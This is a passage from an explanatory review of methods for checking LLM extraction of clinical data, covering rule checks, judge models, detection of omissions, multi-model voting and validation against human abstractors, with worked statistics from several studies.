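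Requiring the model to quote the whole sentence helps a human reviewer, who will then see the word "Father". The schema can also help the model attribute a condition to the right person. In Schwethelm and colleagues' schema for past medical history, each condition has a field for whether it belongs to the patient or a relative, and another for which relative. This lets the model record the father's diabetes correctly, although it may still fail to do so. Quotations don't help catch omissions, because "not documented" has no passage to quote.

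Some systems do not require an exact match. One at US Veterans Affairs, for example, uses phrase filters and similarity scores. Systems can also use a failed match when calculating a confidence score. Later sections cover both approaches.

### Rule checks and retries

Rule checks compare a value with fixed limits or with other fields. One rule rejects the HbA1c of 41%, and another rejects a test date later than the note. "Taking metformin now: present" contradicts "Year metformin stopped: 2021", so a rule can catch that error if the model extracted the year correctly. A rule can also flag the father's diabetes, because an HbA1c of 41 mmol/mol is below the diagnostic threshold. This rule should only raise a warning, since people with well-controlled diabetes can have the same result.

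Schwethelm and colleagues' software flags any body system that the model marked normal while listing abnormal findings for it. It converts temperatures to a single unit and corrects malformed dates. It flags implausible measurements for researchers but leaves the values as written, which makes sense because the mistake may be in the note. Schwethelm and colleagues found that fixing predictable errors with code was more reliable than adding instructions, since each added instruction made the model more likely to apply an exception where it didn't belong.

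Schwethelm and colleagues' software asks the model again after a failed check. This guarantees that the final output satisfies the rules, but it can also hide an error. If a model has marked the heart "normal" and listed a murmur, it can satisfy the rule by changing the status or by deleting the murmur. Deleting the murmur removes the contradiction but leaves an omission that software can't detect. A safer design keeps the first answer and sends the field to a person if the retry changes more than the format.

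### Rules first, then a model

Rules can also do the extraction itself, with a model only for what they cannot handle. Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *Who labels best?*, tested this on 2,923 CT reports about pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists had written the reports with a template of 14 fields but could edit the text afterwards. The rules accepted a field only if its text exactly matched one permitted value and passed consistency checks. They failed on 769 of the 40,922 fields, spread over 420 reports, and only those fields went to a language model. The researchers tried 22 models, and the figures for models below are medians:

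| Method | F1 | Accuracy | Time for all reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules alone | 0.81 | 98.5% | almost none |
| Model alone | 0.95 | 98.8% | 6.7 hours |
| Rules, then model | 0.99 | 99.8% | 1.0 hour |
| Radiologists | 0.92 | 99.5% | 32.2 hours |

The combined method also cut the number of model calls by 85.6%. Its accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the reference standard was based partly on the rules' output. Two radiologists reviewed the 769 failures, but every field the rules had accepted was counted as correct. The combined method could therefore be marked wrong only on the failures, while the models working alone could be marked wrong on any field. Even if the model had got every failure wrong, the combined method would still have scored about 98%.

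Fink and colleagues tested this weak point by comparing 400 randomly chosen accepted fields with values a radiologist had recorded independently. All but one matched, and the mismatch was the radiologist's error. With no extraction errors in 400 fields, the true error rate is probably below 3/400, or 0.75%, which would still allow about 300 wrong values among the 40,000 accepted fields. The audit also left out the 420 reports in which at least one field had failed, where editing by hand is most likely to have caused rule errors in other fields too.

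The model's most common remaining error was choosing a definite value where the radiologists had judged the text impossible to resolve. The rules also marked 146 fields as missing, and these fields never went to the model or counted in the scores. If the rules overlooked a value there, no later step would find it.

Rules work less well on free text. Schwethelm and colleagues' rules handled 99.1% of allergy sections without a model, but only 27.6% of discharge diagnoses and 20.0% of major procedures. To guard against omissions in sections on the patient's condition at discharge, the rules remove each phrase they recognise, and if any text is left, the whole section goes to the model. The rules handled 72.2% of these sections without the model. Across the whole project, applying rules first saved €321, or 14.5% of the cost.

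In 13,744 judgements on individual items, the three doctors who checked the output recorded 454 errors, some of them twice because two doctors had reviewed the same case:

| Error | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Omission | 231 |
| Wrong attribute, such as dose or category | 157 |
| Changed meaning | 42 |
| Invented content | 14 |
| Passage cut off at the wrong line | 10 |

All of these errors had passed the format and rule checks. In one, the note ordered a single dose of furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, but the output listed it as a daily drug. Item accuracy ranged from 92.2% for test results to 99.8% for allergies. It was 95.2% for past medical history, but only about 73% of patients had a history with no errors.

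The doctors did not review the sections that rules alone had extracted, because rules are predictable and easy to inspect. But a faulty rule repeats its mistake on every note with the same wording. Schwethelm and colleagues did compare these sections with the hospital's own coded data. Sex matched in 99.96% of admissions, and discharge destination matched in 96.87% of admissions with a comparable code.

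### Which errors each check can catch

The table shows how the three checks handle the errors from the previous section, assuming the schema has a "not documented" option. Most of the catches in the last column depend on someone having foreseen the error and written a rule for it.

| Wrong output | Schema | Quotation search | Rule check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of HbA1c test: 3 March | no | yes | only if the date is impossible |
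| Type 2 diabetes (patient): present | no | no | warning, from the HbA1c result |
| Angina: present | no | no | only if a rule covers "r/o" |
| Taking metformin now: present | no | no | yes, if the model extracted the year it stopped |
| Date of HbA1c test: 2021 | no | no | no |
| HbA1c: 41% | only if the schema fixes the unit | no | yes |
| PCOS coded as a single ovarian cyst | no | no | no |
| Chest pain: not documented | no | no | only if a rule searches the note for "chest pain" |

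## Checking one model's output with another model

The checks in the previous section cannot detect that "type 2 diabetes" in the invented note refers to the patient's father. Detecting this requires reading the note, which a second language model can do. As a judge model, it receives the document and the first model's output and decides whether the document supports each value. It can also extract the same fields independently, so that software can compare the two sets of answers. Neither method catches an error if the second model makes the same mistake as the first.

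### What judges check well

*VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) uses a model as a judge in a pipeline that searches the notes of patients under 50 in Dallas for six warning symptoms of bowel cancer and any family history of the disease. The first model answers yes or no for each finding and quotes its evidence. A program then searches the note for the quotation, accepting exact or close matches. The judge reads the whole note and checks that the quoted passage affirms the finding, concerns the right person and is still current. If a "yes" fails, another step proposes a correction and the judge checks again, for up to five rounds. People had to settle 1.5% of the claims.

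A clinician labelled 4,033 combinations of note and finding. Precision against those labels rose from 0.764 for the first model alone to 0.849 for the whole pipeline. A rule-based system using ConText, the trigger-phrase method described earlier, was almost as precise (0.846) but found fewer of the documented findings.

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) separately tests the judge's central task, deciding whether a quotation supports a clinical claim. Two people labelled the claims in 70 claim-quotation pairs as fully supported, partially supported or neither. One person agreed with the judge on 91.4% of pairs and the other on 88.6%. They agreed with each other on 91.4%, so the judge did about as well on this task as a third person would have.

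Results elsewhere in healthcare vary more. Across 13 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), judges agreed with experts in 66% to 96% of cases, with a median of 83%. One of those judges agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority in only 51%. Of the 49 studies counted in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 13 used no human experts to validate their judges and another 21 used at most four.

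### The Veterans Affairs study

Doctors often describe a patient's addiction in a note without entering a diagnosis code, partly because of stigma. Researchers at the US Department of Veterans Affairs and Oak Ridge National Laboratory wanted to recover these diagnoses from 919,783 notes on 178,467 patients. There were too many notes to label by hand, and the codes were too incomplete to serve as a reference standard, so the researchers combined several partial checks, described in *A Multi-Stage Validation Framework for Trustworthy Large-scale Clinical Information Extraction* (Mahbub, Dams and colleagues, 2026).

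They first tuned the instructions on 923 other notes that an expert had annotated. Asking the model to reason step by step raised its relaxed F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, from 0.86 to 0.90. Adding worked examples lowered it. They then ran the model on every note for 11 categories of substance:

| Stage | Extractions |
| --- | --- |
| Possible (notes × categories) | 10,117,613 |
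| Model returned some text | 622,551 |
| Phrase filters removed | 81,368 |
| Similarity check removed | 9,457 |
| Remaining | 531,726 |

The phrase filters checked only the short text that the model had extracted. That text had to contain at least one phrase typical of a diagnosis, such as "disorder" or "abuse", and none from a second list that included "history", "denies", "r/o" and "treat". Mahbub and colleagues made the filters strict because they considered a false diagnosis of addiction more harmful than a missed one, which leaves the existing codes unchanged. But strict filters also discard correct answers. For example, "Opioid use disorder, in treatment" would fail because it contains "treat". They did not report how many of the removed diagnoses were correct, so the 14.59% that the two filters removed is not the model's error rate.

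The similarity check used an embedding model to compare the meaning of each extraction with passages in the note. The model turns text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software moved a window the length of the extraction along the note, one character at a time, and kept the highest similarity score. It rejected any extraction that scored below 0.65, a cut-off the researchers chose after looking at the spread of scores.

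For the rarer substances, most of the extractions this check flagged came from nearly empty notes. When a note contained little more than "consult completed" or "see admission note", the model sometimes invented a diagnosis for every substance on the list. The check flagged at least 406 extractions in every category, even for the rarest substances, which is consistent with a few hundred such notes producing eleven false diagnoses each. The false entry in London may have arisen in the same way. Filtering out notes as short as three words before they reached the model would have prevented many of these false diagnoses with almost no effort.

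Neither filter can distinguish a current diagnosis from an old one in a template, so in the last automatic stage another model, gpt-oss-20b, judged the extractions. To save computing time, the researchers used this judge only on the 80,006 notes where the extractor had extracted a diagnosis and the visit had no matching code. The judge marked each extraction correct or incorrect and corrected the ones it rejected. The extractor's relaxed F1 was 0.80 when measured against the judge's answers.

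The F1 calculation used an extraction as its own reference answer whenever the judge accepted it, so a false diagnosis counted as correct if the judge accepted it. The calculation also left out every case where the extractor returned nothing, so the recall of 0.80 behind the F1 reflects words missing from extractions but not diagnoses missed altogether. The judge's reading is not a safe substitute for the truth either, since the same model got 14% of fields wrong when used as an extractor in the endometriosis study. However, the F1 covers the cases without a supporting code, which were probably harder than average.

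A clinical psychologist reviewed a random 100 of these notes. On extractions without a matching code, the psychologist and the judge agreed 87.67% of the time, with a Gwet's AC1 of 0.80. AC1 adjusts agreement for chance:

AC1 = (A − C) / (1 − C), with C = 2q(1 − q),

where A is the observed agreement and q is the average share of extractions that the two raters marked correct. The two published figures imply that q is about 0.74, so on average the raters rejected roughly a quarter of these extractions. On the 100 notes, the extractor's relaxed F1 was 0.82 against the judge's answers and 0.78 against the psychologist's, which means the judge made the extractor look slightly better than it was. The judge was too strict in places as well. It sometimes refused to count "stimulant" as amphetamine when another part of the note named the drug.

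Finally, the researchers tested whether the extracted diagnoses predicted which patients would attend specialist addiction care over the next three months. They measured predictive performance by AUC, the probability that a prediction ranks a random patient who attended above a random one who didn't, so 0.5 is chance. The extractions scored 0.80, the codes 0.76 and both together 0.84. The extractions clearly contain information that the codes lack, but these scores are weak evidence that the extractions are accurate. The prediction used the codes as yes/no flags and the extractions as text, which could include severity and repeated mentions. A wrong extraction can also predict attendance. For example, if the model records a patient's old addiction as current, that patient may well be more likely than most to visit an addiction clinic.

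The extractor, Llama-3.1-8B, was a small model from 2024, chosen partly because it could process a million notes on secure local computers. A current model would probably invent far fewer diagnoses from empty notes. It is less clear that a judge model would catch the errors a stronger extractor still makes, for reasons given below.

### Omissions

When a fact is omitted, a judge model has no value to look up in the document, as it would with a false value. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how much this difference matters, using medical consultation notes and their source transcripts. They took notes that contained every fact on an audited list and made copies with one error each, removing a fact in 293 copies and adding or altering one in 202.

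The eight judges covered every combination of three choices: whether to look only for false content or for missing content too, whether to answer yes/no or with a score from 0 to 10, and whether to ask once or eight times. A judge's accuracy was the share of pairs in which it rated the flawed copy below the intact one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.50. Accuracy ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

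In practice a judge has no intact copy for comparison. It has to flag a flawed note without also flagging too many good ones, and Fox and colleagues set the limit at 10% of good notes. Their five remedies all failed this test:

- **Asking about missing content.** The yes/no judges then flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of intact notes.
- **Scores instead of yes/no answers.** The judges flagged fewer notes of both kinds.
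- **Asking eight times.** The best judge of the eight used this method and caught 8.3% of omissions while flagging 6.5% of intact notes, a difference that could be chance.
- **Rewording the instructions.** An explicit order to report omissions nearly doubled detection in the judge that the researchers themselves run commercially, to 25.6%, but it flagged 12.1% of intact notes.
- **Automatic prompt optimisation.** Software rewrote the instructions repeatedly and kept the versions that scored better. The gains disappeared on new consultations.

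These judges all used one family of models and were not allowed to reason before answering. A judge from a second family caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, but it was still much better at catching added and altered content. Allowing the first family to reason raised a plain judge's paired score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67 on a subset of the notes. The weakness on omissions is therefore partly due to settings, but neither change removed it.

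Turning the search for missing facts into a series of lookups helped most. One method has a model list the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It then grades each fact's importance, checks whether the note includes it, and flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The other method puts the same procedure into a single long prompt and lets the model reason through it.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged | Cost per note |
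| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

The cheaper method finds more omissions but returns only a score, while the more expensive one identifies the missing fact, so a reviewer knows where to look. Both almost always failed when the removed fact was repeated elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such cases, one method caught none and the other caught four. The thresholds also did not work on notes from commercial products, where the single prompt flagged 44.2% of notes that an earlier audit had cleared. With a new threshold, it caught 32.2% of omissions and flagged 5.2% of cleared notes.

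Fox and colleagues did not test structured fields, but a schema makes part of the problem easier because it lists what to look for. A developer can ask whether the document mentions each field marked "not documented", rather than whether anything is missing from the output. Hooman and colleagues' pipeline does this by searching the note again before it accepts a "no". Its published figures still imply a recall of about 0.70, almost the same as the first model's 0.705 on its own, so it missed about three in ten documented findings even with the list.

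Open-ended sections such as past medical history have no fixed list of items to check, so to find omissions the checker would have to list the document's facts without seeing the first model's output. This amounts to extracting the data twice and comparing the results. Omissions made up about half the errors that doctors found in Schwethelm and colleagues' discharge summary tables.

### Agreement between several models

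Poser, Klimas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction*, had three models from different companies extract 18 items from each of 30 German clinic reports on multiple sclerosis. They accepted any value on which at least two models agreed. The combined output differed from the reference standard in 36 of 540 values (6.7%), compared with 52 (9.6%) for the best single model. After reviewing the 36 differences, they judged eight to be real errors (1.48% of all values). The rest were mostly defensible readings or small differences in dates. Neurologists doing the same work made 11 real errors.

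This apparently expert-level accuracy could be lower on new reports, because the researchers had refined their instructions on the same 30 reports. They also didn't inspect the single models' differences in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the low rate of real errors came from combining models.

The vote also gave no warning of its mistakes. The models failed to reach a majority on only three values, so in all 36 differences at least two models had given the same answer. If the models' errors had been independent, their individual error rates imply that two or more would have erred on about 17 of the 540 values. The vote would then have produced at most about 17 differences, less than half the actual number, even if the models that erred had always given the same wrong answer. Ambiguous reports explain part of the excess, since several models may interpret a vague phrase in the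 same reasonable way. Requiring all three models to agree would have sent more values to a person, but it would also have meant more reviewing.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the effect of shared errors as an effective number of judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if the judges always err together. Five small models, each given two different prompts for comparing pairs of chatbot answers, made up a panel of ten judges. The panel had a ρ of 0.21, which makes it worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but had a ρ of 0.56. Together they were worth only about 1.4 judges, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would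 predict. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one of them alone.

Using models from different companies gave little protection, because leading models' errors were about as correlated across providers as within one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that accurate models share more errors, though it also found that having the same developer increased the correlation further. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, errors in pairs of one leading and one small model had a correlation of only 0.07. But a vote among six leading models and five small ones was less accurate than a vote among the three leading models from different companies. A weaker model may be more useful for flagging possible errors in a stronger model's output than for outvoting it.

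Voting can even make results worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Law exams are very different from clinical letters, but models have also agreed on wrong labels for clinical text. In *Clinical Intent Extraction*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) used three models to label planned follow-up actions in clinical notes and dialogues, and automatically accepted labels with high agreement. When people audited those labels, they agreed with 88.4% and overturned the rest, about one in nine.

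Two models can disagree even when both are right. *From API to Action* compared four models extracting data from papers on clinical trials. The models agreed on more than 99% of yes/no items but on only 48.6% of complex descriptions of brain regions, mostly because they worded the same answer differently. Software that compares exact text would send many such fields for human review unnecessarily, which is another reason to use fixed values in the schema.

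### Disputed answers

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (November 2026) examined whether claims are wrong more often when two judge models disagree about them. They studied answers to questions about cardiology guidelines, not patient records. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers from memory, and a smaller model checked each claim against five retrieved guideline passages. GPT-5.4 then acted as a second judge on 300 claims that the smaller model had accepted, and disputed 11 of them. A doctor who couldn't see either verdict reviewed all 11, along with 89 of the undisputed claims. Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong (27.3%), compared with two of the 89 undisputed claims (2.2%).

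With only 11 disputed claims, the true error rate among them could be from about 10% to 57%, but even the low end is above the range for undisputed claims. A dispute is therefore a good reason to check a claim, but undisputed claims need checking too. An error rate of 2.2% among all 289 of them would mean about six errors, twice as many as among the disputed claims, so a reviewer who read only the disputed claims would have caught about a third of the errors. The second judge was also the model that had written the answers, so whatever led it to write a wrong claim may also have led it to accept that claim.

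The two judges also wrongly rejected some of the same claims. Of the 606 claims that the smaller model rejected, only 284 contradicted the guideline, while 235 were correct. The second judge rejected 113 of those 235 too. The pipeline then rewrote rejected claims automatically. Among the claims still marked as wrong in the final answers, 49 were genuine errors, and the rewriting had introduced 17 of them. In a patient record, it is better to send a rejected field to a person than to overwrite it automatically.

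## Validating extraction against human abstractors

Rule checks and judge models catch some wrong fields but miss an unknown number. To estimate that number, people have to read a sample of the documents, fill in the same fields by hand and compare their answers with the model's. Most claims that an extraction system is accurate depend on this kind of comparison. But people make mistakes too, and the sample may be too small, or too unlike the documents the system will process, to support the claim.

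### How abstractors make a reference standard

Two abstractors usually read the same records separately, without seeing the model's output. Any answer they agree on goes into the reference standard. When they disagree, they discuss the record until they settle on an answer or pass it to someone else, a step called adjudication. Flatiron Health, an American company that supplies researchers with data from cancer patients' records, sends disagreements to an in-house review panel, according to *Real-world study of overall survival with palbociclib plus aromatase inhibitor*.

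Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, had two certified abstractors answer 232 national heart registry questions about 25 patients at an American hospital. The abstractors agreed on about 98% of answers before discussing the rest. Two of Anthropic's Claude models, working from documents that abstractors had chosen for each type of question, exactly matched the final answer 87% of the time. Average accuracy was 96% on questions about whether a patient had received a drug or had a particular complication, but 62% on questions about when events happened, such as arrival at the hospital. Carta Healthcare, which ran the study, employed the abstractors.

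Matheson and colleagues suspect that the hard questions did have definite answers, since the abstractors would otherwise have disagreed more often. The 98% overall agreement isn't enough to show whether this is true. The 62% comes from four timing questions, which account for at most 100 of the 4,214 answers, so the abstractors could have disagreed on half of those and still reached 98%.

Agreement can also be much lower. Koevorden and colleagues had two physicians extract data from the records of 60 patients with head and neck cancer, and the physicians disagreed on 29% of values. Registry abstractors are certified and have detailed written definitions for every question, which probably explains part of the difference.

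The protocol for a prostate cancer study, *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), classifies each mismatch between the model and the reference standard as an extraction error, an annotator's error or the result of an ambiguous source. Suppose the schema for the invented note required the exact day on which the patient stopped metformin. One abstractor might record "until 2021" as 1 January and another as 31 December. No change to the model's instructions would resolve that ambiguity, so the researchers plan to report ambiguous sources separately, as a limit on the accuracy that any method could reach.

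### Errors in the reference standard

A database that staff have already filled in by hand is a convenient reference standard because it requires no extra work, but it may contain errors. Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, checked one at the university hospital in Tübingen, where staff had entered up to 61 values per patient for an international radiotherapy study. An experienced medical physicist compared the entries for ten prostate cancer patients with the original German notes and changed about 7.5% of the entries.

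The study's model, Llama-3.1-8B, matched the corrected values 83.8% of the time, so it disagreed with them about twice as often as the staff had. Ten patients are too few to estimate either figure precisely. The physicist also decided the final values, so the reference standard still contains any mistakes the physicist made.

Blank database entries caused more problems. Nachbar and colleagues had developed their instructions on another 90 patients, using the database mostly as it stood. One field was the date of the patient's first ECOG score, which rates how well someone manages everyday activities. For 24 patients, this field was blank but the model returned a date, and each was counted as a mismatch. On review, 23 of the 24 notes did contain a date. Nachbar and colleagues credit the model with finding all 23, but in their patient-by-patient results the model's date is right for only 14.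 One of the other nine was 1 January 1901, the placeholder for missing information. It would therefore be wrong to count all 24 mismatches as the model's errors, or 23 of them as successes.

Researchers at the University of Kentucky also found mistakes in their reference standard. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records*, Klusty, Solie and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to read the records of 100 patients and mark five conditions, including stroke and traumatic spinal cord injury. Each record took about half an hour, and a second person rechecked only a tenth of them. When the researchers checked the model's apparent errors, they found a few diagnoses that the specialists had missed, and experts who reviewed these cases confirmed that the model was right.

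Correcting the reference standard after reviewing only the disagreements is reasonable, but it can only raise the model's score. Suppose the model disagrees with the abstractors on 10 of 100 fields, and a review finds that the abstractors were wrong on four. The model's accuracy rises from 90% to 94%. If the model and the abstractors both missed a diagnosis in three of the 90 matching fields, the true accuracy is 91%, but nobody reviews those fields because the answers match. Reviewers can detect these shared errors by also rechecking a random sample of the matching answers.

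### Comparing the model with a person

Because abstractors make mistakes, a model's score against one of them is hard to interpret alone. Suppose two abstractors, A and B, each get 95% of yes/no fields right and make their mistakes independently. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%.

A model as accurate as the abstractors would also score 90.5% against B, and a perfect model would score only 95%. A reader who saw only the 90.5% figure might conclude that the model was worse than a person. If A's answers were the reference standard, A would score 100% by definition, and no model could score higher.

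A fair comparison scores both the model and one abstractor against a second abstractor, who has filled in the same fields separately. Any mistakes the second abstractor makes then count against both. This works less well if the model makes the same mistakes as the second abstractor, for example because both follow the same flawed guideline, since those mistakes then count as correct. Aaron Cohen, Flatiron's head of oncology research, says in Borfitz (2025), *More Personalized Medicine Possible Using Large Language Models*, that the company's models generally struggle with the same cases as its abstractors.

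#### The lung disease study

Chen's study of interstitial lung disease compared twelve models with three specialist physicians on ten yes/no questions about 100 clinic notes. The physicians answered separately, then met to agree on a reference answer for each question. Measured against those reference answers, the physicians averaged 96.2%, and the best model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 97.5%. Seven of the models did not differ significantly from the physicians, and the other five did significantly worse.

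The physicians' score is probably too high, because each physician helped write the answers that Chen used to grade them. Chen points out that this makes it harder for a model to match them, so it doesn't undermine the main finding. A more serious limitation is that finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the models and physicians perform equally well. The 95% confidence interval for the physicians' average ran from 92.3% to 100%, so a model could be several points better or worse.

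Chen obtained the much narrower interval for gpt-oss-120b, 97.3% to 97.7%, by putting the same 1,000 combinations of note and question to the model ten times. Repetition measures how consistent the model is on these notes but gives little evidence of how accurate it would be on other patients' notes. If each combination were counted once, the interval would be about 96.5% to 98.5%, even assuming the 1,000 answers were independent.

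Accuracy also depended on the question. Almost every model identified sarcoidosis, which doctors usually confirm with a biopsy, nearly perfectly. Accuracy was generally between 80% and 90% on whether a patient's respiratory symptoms had worsened. In some notes, clinicians recorded more coughing in one section and "clinically stable" in another, often because they had copied text forward from an earlier visit. The physicians also disagreed more on this question.

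Chen then asked two of the models to choose among seven categories of lung disease instead of answering yes or no:

| Model | Yes/no questions | Choice of seven categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 91.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.0% | 88.0% |

Some of the drop may be due to the instructions, which Chen had refined over several rounds for the yes/no questions but not for this one. The models sometimes returned a ranked list of possible diseases. Chen counted any answer containing "unclassifiable" as that category and otherwise took the first disease named. This rule follows clinical practice, but another could have given a different accuracy.

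#### Fields that both abstractors left blank

Manghnani, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Model (LLM)-Based Clinical Abstraction of Electronic Health Records*, had two abstractors at Tempus, a company that sells cancer tests and data, read the records of 222 lung cancer patients. The model supplied a value for 38.5% of the biomarker fields that both abstractors had left blank. (A biomarker here is a feature of the tumour that helps doctors choose a drug.) This happened mainly because the model often included Tempus's own tests, while the abstractors were supposed to enter only results from outside laboratories. The 38.5% figure therefore overstates how often the model invented values.

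The researchers measured the model's agreement with each abstractor using a version of the chance-adjusted coefficient described in the previous section. Agreement was at least 0.96 for basic facts such as sex and date of birth, and 0.81 to 0.86 for the patient's first treatment. They did not report how well the abstractors agreed with each other. Without that figure, we can't tell whether agreement on first treatment was lower because the model was worse than a person or because treatment histories are hard for anyone to abstract.

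### Flatiron's VALID framework

Flatiron included the comparison with a second abstractor in a broader procedure called VALID. *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data* (Estevez, Singh and colleagues, 2025) divides VALID into measuring the accuracy of each variable, automatically checking for implausible or contradictory data, and replicating analyses whose results are already known. A variable is a field or small group of fields that a researcher will analyse, such as a diagnosis and its date.

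Measuring accuracy for each variable is not enough because small errors can add up. In *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?*, Cohen (2025) gives the example of a date that is wrong by a few days, which can put events in the wrong order. If a treatment appears to start before the diagnosis, the patient may drop out of an analysis, even though both dates were within a 30-day tolerance. Accuracy can also differ between drugs or groups of patients, so it may be good on average but poor for the patients a researcher wants to study.

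#### Cancer progression in 14 cancer types

Progression means that a cancer has grown or spread. Researchers use the date of progression to calculate progression-free survival, a common measure of whether a treatment works. Cohen, Krismer and Magee (2025), in *Using large language models for scalable extraction of real-world progression events*, used a Claude model to find progression events and their dates in records of 14 cancer types. They scored both the model and one human abstractor against a second abstractor's answers.

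Flatiron Health (2025) announced F1 scores "similar to expert human abstractors", while the company's summary by Cohen and colleagues says the model "approached" expert performance. Neither gives the scores, but both describe the estimates of progression-free survival as nearly identical. Cohen told Borfitz that the model did less well than the company wanted on endometrial cancer, melanoma and a common type of liver cancer. It had trouble distinguishing the tests that first diagnosed advanced disease from early signs of progression.

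Nearly identical survival estimates are only limited evidence that the model extracts dates accurately. If the model dates progression a month too early in some patients and a month too late in as many others, the median may barely change. Those errors are acceptable if a researcher needs only the median for the whole group, but they would bias a comparison of two drugs if the early dates were mostly in patients taking one and the late dates in patients taking the other.

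#### Prostate cancer in the UK

In *Extending the Validation of Accuracy for Large Language Model*, Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues (2026) applied VALID to 13,901 British patients with prostate cancer. Two abstractors separately read the records of 587 patients. Dates up to 30 days apart counted as matching. The model's F1 was within 2.6 percentage points of abstractor performance for the date of first diagnosis, and within 2.3 points for the date of metastatic diagnosis, when doctors found that the cancer had spread.

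These gaps don't show how many dates were wrong. If the abstractors' F1 was 95%, the model's was at least about 92%, but if theirs was 80%, the model's could have been about 77%. Cohen argues that people understand a gap more easily than a precision or recall figure alone. A gap is enough to judge whether the model can replace an abstractor, but a researcher who needs to know how far to trust the dates also needs the scores themselves.

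For the plausibility check, the researchers looked at how many patients had undergone surgery to remove the prostate. Surgeons usually perform it before the cancer has spread, so it should be rare among patients who had metastases when first diagnosed. The figure for these patients was 0.3%, compared with 15.2% for patients whose cancer had come back after earlier treatment. A much higher figure in the first group would have suggested that the model was confusing the two groups or misdating diagnoses.

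The replication compared the model's dataset with one made by abstractors and with the national cancer registry:

| Measure | Model's dataset | Comparison | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median survival, drugs that block male hormone signals | 44.8 months | 42.3 months | abstractors |
| Median survival, taxane chemotherapy | 37.1 months | 37.0 months | abstractors |
| One-year survival, stage III | 98.9% | 97.7% | registry |
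| One-year survival, stage IV | 85.4% | 84.3% | registry |
| Already metastatic at diagnosis, 2021 | 18.6% | 16.4% | registry |
| Prostate removed, 2021 | 15.6% | 14.6% | registry |

The two median survival figures are for patients with advanced disease and are measured from metastatic diagnosis. In the abstractors' dataset, the 95% interval for the first row is 38.7 to 47.8 months, so a real difference of a few months in either direction is possible. In the fifth row, the model's dataset has about 13% more metastatic cases than expected from the registry figure. Comparing totals can't show whether the model recorded metastases that weren't there or the hospitals in Flatiron's database treat sicker patients than the country as a whole.

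In *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer*, an American application of VALID, Ward, Qian and colleagues (2026) found a discrepancy that scores for single variables would not reveal. They used a model to build a dataset of 373,524 patients. For three variables, the model's F1 was between 0.5% and 2.1% below that of abstractors. But the share of patients who received more than one course of drug treatment while their metastatic cancer still responded to hormone therapy was 3.3% higher in the model's dataset than in the abstractors' dataset. Doctors usually change treatment once the cancer has stopped responding, so some of the extra courses may be errors in dates or disease status.

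All of this evidence comes from Flatiron's validation of its own product. The company sells the data, employs every author of both prostate studies, and belongs to the Roche group, a drug maker. Its staff devised the framework, and it decides which variables and analyses to publish. The method is sound and the figures may well be right, but outsiders can't check them without access to the records. An independent team could test the claims by re-abstracting a random sample. Companies that want to use extracted data to support a drug application must also meet regulators' evidence requirements.

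### How many fields to check

Suppose abstractors check 300 randomly chosen fields and find no errors. If the system's true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest error rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%.

Finding no errors in 300 fields rules out error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not rates below that. In a database of a million fields, a 1% error rate would mean 10,000 wrong values. When no errors are found, the upper limit on the error rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of fields checked. This calculation assumes that errors occur independently, but they tend to cluster in difficult documents, so 300 fields from 300 letters are better evidence than 300 fields from ten letters.

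Sample size limits how precisely the error rate can be estimated for each field in the schema. In Matheson and colleagues' study, 61 of the 157 questions with at least 20 answers had perfect accuracy, including whether the patient had diabetes. But the study had only 25 patients, and even a field with no errors in 25 answers could have a true error rate as high as about 11%.

When researchers expect some errors, they can choose the sample size from the precision they want:

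n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²,

where p is the expected accuracy and E is the margin of error at 95% confidence. Schwethelm and colleagues assumed an accuracy of 80% and a margin of 6 percentage points, which gives the 171 cases per section mentioned earlier. Someone who expects 95% accuracy and wants a margin of 1 point needs 1,825. At half an hour per record, as in Kentucky, that is more than 900 hours of reading, before a second abstractor has opened a single record.

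### Rare conditions

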